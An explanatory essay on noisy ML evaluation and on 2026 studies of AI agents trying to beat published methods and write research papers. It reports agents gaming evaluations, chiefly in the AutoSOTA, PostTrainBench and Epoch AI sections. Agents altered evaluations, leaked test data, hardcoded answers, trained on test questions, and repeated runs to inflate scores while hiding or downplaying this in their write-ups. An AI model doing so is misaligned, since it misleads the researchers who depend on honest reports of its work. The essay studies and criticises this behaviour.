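To report gains honestly, authors would have to choose settings on validation data kept separate from the test set and give the baseline as many tuning attempts as the new method. They should also state how many attempts they made and report an average over several runs with its uncertainty. If the student trains each version once, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42 points, so a gain of 0.4 can't be distinguished from luck. With ten runs of each version, the standard error falls to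 0.13, and a 0.4-point gain is about three times the standard error. Averaging does not remove the error from using a limited set of test images, which the student would have to estimate separately.

Musgrave and colleagues tuned each loss function with 200 trainings, in 50 rounds of four, before the ten final runs. A student with one graphics card may not be able to run that many. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether it came from one attempt or twenty.

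### Choosing the tasks

Even with fair runs, the winner can depend on which tasks the researchers use. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of language understanding. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first depending on the choice. The order of the top three differed among almost 60 of the 70 choices. In a similar test with 32 image models and 19 tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with the overall ranking, where 1 means identical order.

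Reviewers often ask for results on a familiar benchmark, which limits authors' choice of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that tried to improve pretrained language models, and all of them used an earlier collection called GLUE. Most of GLUE's tasks require a model to relate two pieces of text, which suits the Transformer. They thought a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs. Fields without standard tests have the opposite problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted more than 20 public datasets in the recommender papers, most of them used in only one or two papers, so authors had many chances to find a dataset on which their method won.

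### Rankings that survived new data

Many groups reuse the same public test images, so some of the progress in image classification might be adaptation to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Then they evaluated models from about a decade of research on both the old and new images.

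Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. The newest models lost the least. Since they came after the most tuning, they should have lost the most if researchers had adapted their models to the old images. The order of the models hardly changed, and a one-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

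By this rule the student's 0.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 would become about 0.7 points on new images. But the rule comes from models whose accuracy ranged from 83% to 98%, and it is less informative about two models with similar accuracy. On the old ImageNet test the best model scored 82.9% and the fourth best 82.5%, a gap of 0.4 points. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the fourth-placed model moved up to first while the former leader fell to third.

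Kaggle competitions let entrants submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often automatic hyperparameter searches end with settings that do better on validation data but worse on new data than settings found earlier in the search. This did not happen in about 60% of searches.

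These results do not show that the gains in the recommender and metric-learning papers were real. Recht and colleagues ran the models themselves, and Kaggle scores every entrant in the same way, but in an ordinary paper the authors produce their competitors' scores as well as their own. Papers can therefore exaggerate their gains by running older methods badly, even on a benchmark that ranks methods correctly when each is run properly.

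### How a field can advance on noisy gains

A field can also advance when most of its individual gains are noise. Suppose researchers try 100 changes to a method. Twenty of the changes add 0.4 points each, and the other 80 add nothing. Each researcher trains the old and the new version once, so the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, as in the earlier example. Researchers publish every measured gain of at least 0.4 points.

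Half of the 20 useful changes pass this test, and so do about 17% of the 80 useless ones, by luck. That gives 24 published gains, of which 14 come from luck, and the reported gains add up to about 16 points. If later researchers adopt all 24 changes and the real gains add together, the method improves by 4 points. That is a quarter of what the papers reported, but it is real progress, even though any one paper was more likely wrong than right. Armstrong and colleagues, whom Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite, found something similar in document search in 2009, where many published improvements "don't add up".

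In this example, more than half of the authors published by luck, so a single paper is poor evidence that its author found anything. Hiring committees that count papers would reward the lucky authors as much as the others. A publication is therefore worth less as a credential than it appears, though the knowledge is worth more than the individual papers suggest.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whose work is the source of the "iron rule" that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, has tried to explain why competition on public test sets worked. Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock it away. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not its scores. A dataset called ImageNot supports his argument. Its creators matched the size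 of ImageNet but used noisy images from the web to make the dataset as different as possible. The main ImageNet-era model designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Researchers could therefore try ideas on CIFAR-10 with little compute and scale up the promising ones.

Hardt and Avrim Blum also designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, to ignore small gains. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) explains that the Ladder shows entrants a new score only if it is a statistically significant improvement on their previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants cannot chase differences in the third decimal place. A research field gets some of the same protection if its members build only on methods that clearly beat the previous best, but less if conferences publish every small gain and later authors copy them all.

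### Leaderboards for language models

Hardt does not expect the stability of the ImageNet years to carry over to language models. These models train on much of the internet, and a weaker model may do better on a test because its training data included more material similar to the test. Training every model briefly on the same task data before the test would correct for this. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

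Selective reporting also occurs with language models. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It rates each model by its wins and losses, taking into account the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories during the same period.

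Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could contribute. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If those margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would beat the average by about 21 points. Real differences between versions would increase that lead. They also simulated the gain but give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses this.

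Private testing also gives companies more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the contest data, while 83 models with open weights shared about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Chatbot Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

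Rankings of coding agents also depend on the benchmark. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two benchmarks that ask agents to make software run faster. Eight submissions appeared on both, and the benchmarks disagreed about which was better in 9 of the 28 possible pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree in about 14. One submission's rank differed by five places. Part of the disagreement came from the scoring rules, since applying a rule like the first benchmark's to the second's results reduced the disagreements to 6. Eight submissions are too few to say how often this happens, but a lead on one such leaderboard is weak evidence of a lead on another.

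Agents make each attempt cheaper, which makes selective reporting easier. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper had an independent 10% chance of being accepted, submitting 20 would give a developer an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

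## Experiments in which AI agents try to beat published methods

If agents can do the work of an incremental paper, they should be able to improve the score of a published method. Several research groups tested this in 2026. The broadest test comes from *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, in which Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) of Princeton University turned 1,000 papers into a collection of runnable tasks called Scientist World. In each task, an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. On ten of these tasks, agents beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch.

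### How a paper becomes a task

Lu and colleagues began with 124,816 AI preprints from January 2025 to March 2026. A language model read each paper's opening pages, rated its quality and assigned it to one of five types. It classed 75.9% as papers that propose a method and measure how well it performs. The others introduced a benchmark or dataset, reported findings, proved theorems, or surveyed a field or argued a position. The researchers kept only the method papers for closer analysis, because only these give an agent a number to improve. Scientist World therefore provides evidence only about method papers, which are the most common type of AI paper and the type whose value is in dispute.

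The selection also favoured papers that are cheap to reproduce. A model scored each remaining paper from 0 to 10 for quality, q, and for difficulty of reproduction, r, and Lu and colleagues ranked the papers by

u = √((q/10) × (1 − r/10)).

A paper with quality 8 and difficulty 2 scores 0.80, while one with quality 9 and difficulty 8 scores only 0.42. From 8,987 feasible papers, 1,000 were selected, with some balancing so that large subjects did not crowd out small ones.

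AI agents built the tasks in nine passes, and no person reviewed the results. Three reproducers in turn wrote code for the paper's method, or adapted the authors' code, and ran it until the results supported the paper's main claim. Three designers turned that code into a task by describing the problem without revealing the method, choosing the metrics and listing what a competitor may not change. A packager made sure the task would run on other machines, and two verifiers looked for errors. Different language models took turns, so that one could catch another's mistakes. In 37% of the tasks, a later agent sent the work back at least once.

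One of the papers is about whether a Transformer can train without normalization. The agents kept this question but replaced ImageNet with a much smaller version called ImageNet-50. A competitor must raise accuracy without using a larger model, more data or different pre-training. Other tasks have similar rules. For example, if a paper improves Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, an agent may not replace Mamba with a Transformer, because a higher score would not show how to improve Mamba.

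The tasks are much smaller than the original experiments. The median task took 0.4 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) to build. Builders could shrink the model, the dataset or the training run as long as the scientific question stayed the same. Lu and colleagues report that 99% of the reproduced methods scored within a set margin of the published results. But one of their automatic checks is lenient enough to accept a reproduced accuracy that differs from the published one by up to 30 points, so a method that reached 90% in its paper could enter the collection at 61%.

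### How an attempt gets its score

A typical task has 32 metrics on different scales, half of them hidden from the agent, so Lu and colleagues combine them into one number called Frontier-Normalized Improvement:

FNI = 100 Σ w·δ/(σ·b).

The sum runs over the metrics. For each one, δ is the agent's gain over the reproduced method, with the sign reversed if lower values are better, and w is the metric's weight. To find σ, Lu and colleagues ran a fixed group of leading models on the task and took the standard deviation of their gains on that metric. b is the average absolute value of the group's scores on the whole paper, and dividing by it gives every paper equal influence on a model's average. An agent that matches the reproduced method gets an FNI of 0, and 100 is the typical size of the group's scores.

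Suppose a paper has two metrics, each with a weight of 0.5. An agent gains 1.0 on the first, where the spread σ is 1.0, and loses 0.2 on the second, where the spread is 0.5. If b is 0.8, the first metric contributes 0.5 × 1.0/(1.0 × 0.8) = 0.625 and the second contributes 0.5 × (−0.2)/(0.5 × 0.8) = −0.25. The sum is 0.375, so the FNI is 37.5.

This agent beat the paper on the overall score even though it did worse on one of the two metrics. It would have matched the paper's overall score if it had lost 0.5 on the second metric. A designer agent sets the original weights, and Lu and colleagues then adjust them so that metrics on which the models differ more count for more. An attempt's success can therefore depend on an AI system's judgement of which results matter most to a paper.

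FNI also does not measure the practical size of an improvement. If all the models gain about a hundredth of a point on one paper and about ten points on another, a typical gain on either paper scores about 100. The 84% and 74% likewise count every improvement on the hidden metrics, however small.

### What the agents achieved in Scientist World

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models from seven companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attempt could use up to 30 GPU-hours and 200 turns. Claude Fable 5 was best at improving existing methods. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were the top two at designing new ones, followed by GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. A model's rank on one kind of work was only loosely related to its rank on the other.

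Overfitting to the visible metrics was uncommon, even though the agents could test against them as often as they liked. Only 8% of attempts to improve a method, and 5% of attempts to design one, gained on the visible metrics and lost on the hidden ones. Agents that used more computing power or took more turns did not score noticeably better. Lu and colleagues conclude that the leading models succeeded because they did better research. They support this with a language model's ratings of each attempt, which correlated closely with the scores, but one of the five qualities it rated was how far the attempt had moved the metric.

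The largest statistical weakness is that all these attempts were on the same ten papers. If one paper has an obvious flaw, all sixteen models will probably succeed on it, and their success would be weak evidence about how they would do on another paper. In the extreme case where success depends entirely on the paper, the standard error of the 84% figure is √(0.84 × 0.16/10), or about 12 percentage points, and that of the 74% figure is about 14. The true values for papers of this kind could therefore be well below or above those reported. The ten papers were also among the cheaper ones in a collection that already favoured cheap papers.

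A further experiment suggests that thinking of such improvements is not very hard. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on records of earlier attempts and the scores their ideas received. It then proposed one idea for each of ten papers it had not trained on, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, implemented them. Training raised the median FNI from 41 to 106. Even before training, the median idea beat the reproduced method, so much of the success came from the stronger model's ability to implement and tune whatever idea it received.

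Some models' training data may also have included these papers, or later papers that improve on them. Lu and colleagues removed the paper's solution from the files when agents had to start from scratch, but they could not remove what a model had already learned. An agent that correctly applies a published improvement from memory is useful, but it has not discovered anything.

### From a problem to a finished paper

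Agents in Scientist World receive a prepared task and return a method, but a conference paper also needs a motivation, ablations and answers to reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that attempts all of this. It starts with the problem from an accepted paper and produces a new method, working code and a complete manuscript.

The system first lists weaknesses in the published method. It generates ideas for fixing them, ranks the ideas by novelty, and tests the top-ranked ones on a small part of the benchmark. Ideas that beat the reproduced method there go on to the full benchmark, where they must beat the original result. Promising ideas that fall short get up to two rounds of tuning, and the system drops the rest. It repeats this process for up to four rounds, combining untried ideas with revisions of earlier ones. It then picks the best idea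 and runs ablations to see where the gain comes from.

An agent then writes the paper, and an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, other agents revise the text and run more experiments to answer the criticisms. A final agent decides whether the paper meets the conference's standard or whether the idea needs more work.

Nam and colleagues ran the system on 107 problems from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. It beat the published method on 86 of them (80%). The median gain was 7.7%, but a minority of very large gains raised the average to 25.2%. On the NeurIPS problems, producing a paper took about 2.5 days and cost $3,765 on average, including model use and rented machines. If the 21 failures had cost as much as the successes, each success would have cost about $4,700 in total. The real cost was probably lower, because the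 system stops before the expensive writing and review stages when none of its ideas works.

One of the resulting methods closely resembles the work in an ordinary incremental paper. TS-RAG, a NeurIPS 2025 method, forecasts a time series by looking up similar stretches of past data. ScientistTwo added a step that splits the retrieved data into slow trends and fast fluctuations and learns how much weight to give each. The average squared error across seven datasets fell from 0.1940 to 0.1892, about 2.5%. The absolute error fell by less than 0.2%, and on electricity data the new method was slightly worse on both measures. A student could easily have written this paper, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked whether the gain was larger than the noise.

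The system can also improve on its own work. Nam and colleagues started it on a published method for splitting text into the pieces that language models read. It beat that method by 10.9%, then its own result by 9.6%, and then that second result by 8.2%. At the system's average pace, three such rounds take a little over a week, whereas the student's result in the earlier example remained the best published for a few months before general models overtook it.

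### Who judged the papers

Most of the evidence that these papers are good enough to publish comes from AI reviewers. One of them, ScholarPeer, would accept 91.9% of the papers, but the system uses ScholarPeer's comments to revise its drafts. Nam and colleagues therefore added a second AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the writing. It would accept 72.1% of the system's papers, compared with 76.3% of the human-written NeurIPS papers in the sample and 96.9% of the ICML papers, which the conference had selected as spotlights.

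The two reviewers' scores diverge as the system revises its papers on the ICML problems:

| Rounds of simulated review | ScholarPeer: average score | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford reviewer: average score | Stanford reviewer: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The average score from ScholarPeer, the reviewer inside the system, rises by 2.4 points, while the outside reviewer's rises by 0.1, so the system was partly learning what ScholarPeer scores highly. The first round increases the number of papers that pass the outside reviewer's threshold, but the second does not.

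Human reviewers gave a similar assessment to the outside reviewer's, though a less precise one. Nine experienced reviewers compared ScientistTwo's 33 papers on NeurIPS problems with accepted human-written papers, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means equal quality. The average score was 3.0. ScientistTwo scored 3.5 for its choice of baselines and benchmarks and 2.9 for the soundness of its methods, though a difference of 0.1 is too small to mean much with nine reviewers. The reviewers saw only the successes, because the system produced no paper for the five NeurIPS problems on which it failed. Nam and colleagues, who built the system, also ran the evaluation.

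They acknowledge that the system does not consistently reach the level of a spotlight paper, and that it produces local refinements more readily than fundamentally new theories. But hiring committees mostly count ordinary accepted papers, and they can no longer tell whether the author of such a paper spent six months doing the research or a few thousand dollars running an AI system.

### Small edits and invalid gains

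Some improvements on published methods require little work. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and partner institutions, describes a cheaper system of eight cooperating agents that find a paper's code, repair it, measure its score and try to raise that score. The system beat the reported methods of 105 papers from eight conferences, taking about five hours per paper. It considered only papers with public code that ran at reasonable cost.

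Li and colleagues put the average gain at nearly 10%. Nam and colleagues used a language model to extract the gains from AutoSOTA's results and calculated an average of 7.5% and a median of 2.7%. Percentages like these are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the measure used. The student's gain on CIFAR-10, from 95.0% to 95.4%, is a 0.4% improvement in accuracy but an 8% reduction in errors.

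AutoSOTA is designed to avoid simple tuning. If its last three changes only adjusted parameters, the next one must be structural, and a structural change gets up to five further attempts before the system abandons it. Li and colleagues conclude that it can find new designs and algorithms. Nam and colleagues disagree after examining its changes to five ICLR papers that ScientistTwo also attempted. They found no new algorithmic component in any of them, only configuration changes of at most a few lines.

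In one case, AutoSOTA increased the number of search processes in an algorithm from 15 to 20. The score rose by 7.3%, but the algorithm did 33% more evaluations in each round. In another, the system made a solver faster by cutting its steps from 50 to 10, but did not report whether the solutions still satisfied the problem's constraints. In a third, it changed only how it presented the model's internal signals to an AI judge, and when AutoSOTA repeated the evaluation, the score was below the original.

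Nam and colleagues have an interest in making AutoSOTA, a rival system, look shallow, and they examined 5 of its 105 successes. On the ICLR papers that both systems improved, AutoSOTA reported larger gains, with a median of 5.0% against 2.2%, though the two systems often measured different things. Still, the examples are specific enough to be informative, and they resemble the faults that Musgrave and colleagues found in papers by people, where the gain came from a larger network or an unreported setting.

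ScientistTwo found a variant of a model for medical signals that beat the published method on five of six metrics, but rejected it because its ablations showed that the gain came from general training techniques instead of the proposed idea. AutoSOTA, which has a less strict rule, counted a similar change, which widened the network and altered the training settings, as a 4.45% improvement. Both rules are defensible if the aim is a better model, but only ScientistTwo's helps a reader learn why the model is better.

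Agents also cheat unless something stops them. Li and colleagues found that early versions of AutoSOTA altered the evaluation, leaked test data into training or wrote expected answers into the code more often than anticipated. The researchers added rules against this, including one against reporting the best run instead of an average over several runs, but the rules did not prevent the change to the AI judge.

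Other systems have similar problems. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five AI systems had written about problems in computer systems. For the worst system, re-running the code confirmed the reported score in only 42% of papers. The share of papers whose method matched the code ranged from 20% to 80% across the four systems that Meng and colleagues had not built, compared with 14 of 15 papers from their own. Language models judged whether the methods matched the code, and the auditors had built the system that did best, but the score check is easy to repeat. Somebody therefore still has to check any gain that an agent reports.

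### Agents improving a training run

Other experiments ask agents to improve a training process without a published paper, using a program to score the result. *AutoScientists* (2026) had agents modify the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment trained the model for five minutes on one GPU, then scored how well it predicted a fixed sample of text. Three teams of agents worked in parallel on the network, the training algorithm and the schedule. They found seven improvements, one of which was a recalibration of the starting score to account for noise. The agents' changes were scored on the same text sample throughout the search, so the final score overstates how well they would do on new text.

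*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a similar contest, in which agents work for several days to train a small model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. Records must be averaged over eight runs with different random starting points to reduce noise. The choice of harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, made little difference to the records compared with the noise.

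Agents have done less well at post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to raise a small model's score on a chosen test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers trained. On one narrow test of whether a model calls software tools correctly, an agent's model scored higher than the developers' version. Some agents cheated too, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Kirgis and colleagues add that people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out.

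By November a more specialised system, described in *TrainExplorer* (2026), had raised the score on the tool-calling test to 92%, compared with 85% for the developers' models, but it still scored lower overall. The developers had far more computing power and trained for many abilities at once, so the comparison understates what agents achieved in ten hours. It also shows that narrow targets, which incremental papers usually choose, are much easier to beat than broad ones.

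In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) let agents modify the model that ranks search suggestions on one of Meta's platforms. Over 31 days the agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes. In a controlled test on real users that lasted more than a week, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08% to 0.38%. Some of the changes were ideas from the literature that the team had never tried.

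The 325 accepted changes can't be counted as 325 discoveries, because some may have passed by chance. An agent kept a change if it reduced prediction error by at least 0.0005 compared with an unchanged model trained at the same time. Meta's engineers set that threshold from the average difference between earlier runs that measured noise. If this means the average absolute difference between two identical models, and such differences follow a normal distribution, about 21% of useless changes would pass. The agents accepted 29.6% of the changes they tested. The engineers therefore describe the acceptances as search decisions, and they relied on the test with users to establish whether the final model was better.

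People also did important parts of the work. In an earlier campaign, the agents had optimised a metric that rewarded easy predictions, and their gains did not reliably benefit users. Engineers diagnosed this and chose a new metric. They also suggested ideas when progress stalled and told the agents to stop repeating failed ones. The final model made search suggestions slower to appear, which the agents' metric did not penalise. The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, so few academic groups could repeat it.

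### How strong was the human competitor?

Scientist World, ScientistTwo and AutoSOTA compare agents with methods from papers that were finished before the agents started. The researchers stopped when they had enough for a submission or when the deadline arrived, not when they ran out of improvements. A published method is therefore easy to beat for anyone who later has its code and a fixed test, and the next human paper on the subject usually beats it too. Comparing agents with researchers would require giving a competent student the same code, the same metrics and the same few days.

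A simple calculation shows how easily a high success rate can arise. Agents in Scientist World ran 25 experiments per attempt on average. If each experiment had an independent 7% chance of finding a real improvement, an attempt would succeed with probability

1 − 0.93²⁵ ≈ 0.84.

An agent can thus match the reported success rate with ideas that fail more than nine times out of ten. The real process is less tidy, since many experiments are bug fixes or variations on one idea, but the example shows why agents with mediocre ideas could beat most papers. They can keep trying cheaply, which is most of what an incremental paper requires.

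The published method was an even weaker competitor in Scientist World, because agents had rebuilt it on a smaller problem. Its settings were chosen for the original problem and may not be the best for a smaller one. A new agent could spend up to 30 GPU-hours on tuning, while the median task had taken less than half a GPU-hour to build. The hidden metrics prevent an agent from fitting the test, but they do not correct for this unequal effort. A gain on ImageNet-50 may also vanish at the original scale, since, as Davidson points out, some methods become more or less useful with scale.

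Weak baselines cannot fully explain the agents' success. In the ScientistTwo study, the ICML problems came from papers that reviewers had picked out as especially good, and the system had to beat the original result on the full benchmark. It still improved on the published result in 49 of 64 problems (77%), compared with 87% for ordinary NeurIPS papers.

AI agents sometimes fail to beat a baseline even after many attempts at a task with a clear score, at least with models of GPT-5's generation. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) automatically generated 555 machine-learning tasks and gave GPT-5, an older model, up to 256 attempts at each. GPT-5 beat the baseline at least once on 360 tasks and never on the other 195, including 72 on which it produced no valid solution. It beat the baseline consistently on only 175 tasks. The baselines came from GPT-5 itself rather than from published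 papers, so these failures do not show that human methods are hard to beat.

In all of these experiments, someone other than the competing agent had already decided what to measure and supplied a program to measure it. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents do much worse on open-ended research questions, where they have to decide what to measure themselves.

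## Experiments in which AI agents take on open research questions

Many research questions have no score to improve. Someone who asks how to control a chatbot's personality has to decide which data would answer the question, what makes a comparison fair, and whether a failed idea deserves another try. Few experiments have tested agents on such questions, because a program cannot grade the answers and an expert may need days to do it. In those experiments, agents have mostly handled the engineering well but written poor papers.

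### Shadow evaluations

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, introduced the most demanding of these tests, which they called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, researches it and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot remember the answer or find it online, and the graders have thought about the question for months, whereas a conference reviewer may spend a few hours on a paper.

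The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how precisely a developer can control a language model's persona, the character it takes on in conversation. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data such a model learned from. For example, if a hospital starts admitting older patients, predictions from its old records become less reliable.

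Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional GPU credit, and web access. The agents could get criticism from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a software fault, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

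The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the original authors. When a new result seemed to overturn its conclusion, the Toronto agent checked the statistics and found an error. Most of the coauthors Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

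The papers were still clear rejections. On NeurIPS's six-point scale, the personas paper received a 2 and the Toronto paper a 1. The Toronto agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that the model contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The surveyed coauthors had given the agents a median 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

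### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures: poor judgment about what makes a publishable result, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to start over, poor use of resources, and drift from instructions.

The original authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and took a weak result as proof that an idea was wrong. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The Toronto agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. Because both agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too early, they were left with the least interesting one.

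The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later named. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were accurate about how little they contributed. The reviews were long lists that mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight. A student might make this mistake too, but a supervisor would probably point out which of the twelve comments could get the paper rejected.

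Neither agent started over. The Toronto agent had about 110 hours left when it gave up its last approach. It could have launched a fresh subagent with no record of the failures, but it wrote a paper about the negative result instead. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this, because those instructions required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had none to offer.

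Both agents also left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the draft. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour and underestimate how much they can do themselves. The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which at NeurIPS means rejection without full review.

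The coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to lock onto an early belief. The cause matters for predicting what will improve, because better software might fix an agent that forgets its deadline, but an agent that lacks ideas would need a better model.

### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the Toronto question to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, its developer's own harness. A program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new review of its draft. The first agent had underspent, but this one used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when it found one to develop. Its experiments were again too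 small to settle anything, and it contributed nothing new, but unlike the first agent, it found a real dataset in which the distribution had shifted.

These experiments cover only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and are coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. All of this could have lowered the grades, but it cannot explain the extra page, or a personas paper with no figures in its main text where the original paper had 15.

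A more basic problem is that nobody gave a person the same six days. The original authors took months, and a new doctoral student working alone for a week might also have produced a rejected paper. The results therefore show that the agents fell short of a finished NeurIPS submission, but they show much less about how the agents compare with the students who write most of those submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also chose questions that need some creativity, and say that their findings may not extend to incremental questions.

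### Reinventing a recent method

A test by Epoch AI falls between the shadow evaluations and the contests over benchmark scores, because the agents knew which score to raise but had to work out what kind of idea would raise it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method, and had to invent something better without internet access.

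GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small gain, apparently by copying older methods that it had access to. On a generous reading, the gain was 35% of SDPO's, but Sol's method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the gain at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method had almost no effect, with a gain of 2% of SDPO's according to the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026).

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats.

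GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the shadow evaluations, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One run in each test proves little, but the contrast fits the difference between the tasks. Searching for a lucky run helps an agent only when it has a number to report. If that explains the contrast, agents' claims most need checking on the tasks where agents do best.

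Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test no longer showed whether they could invent the method themselves. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still did not match the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out remain obstacles.

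Epoch AI picked SDPO because it worked, which makes the comparison somewhat harsh on the agents. Many people who try to improve the training of language models find nothing as good, and most of them never publish the attempt. A fairer human baseline would be the average result of several research groups with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, which might be a good deal lower than SDPO's gain. The test is still useful evidence that a clear score does not by itself lead an agent to a new method.

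### AI-written papers at conferences

Several developers have tested AI systems on open-ended research by sending their papers to reviewers who did not know which papers were AI-written. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist, a system that thinks of an idea within a given area, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system.

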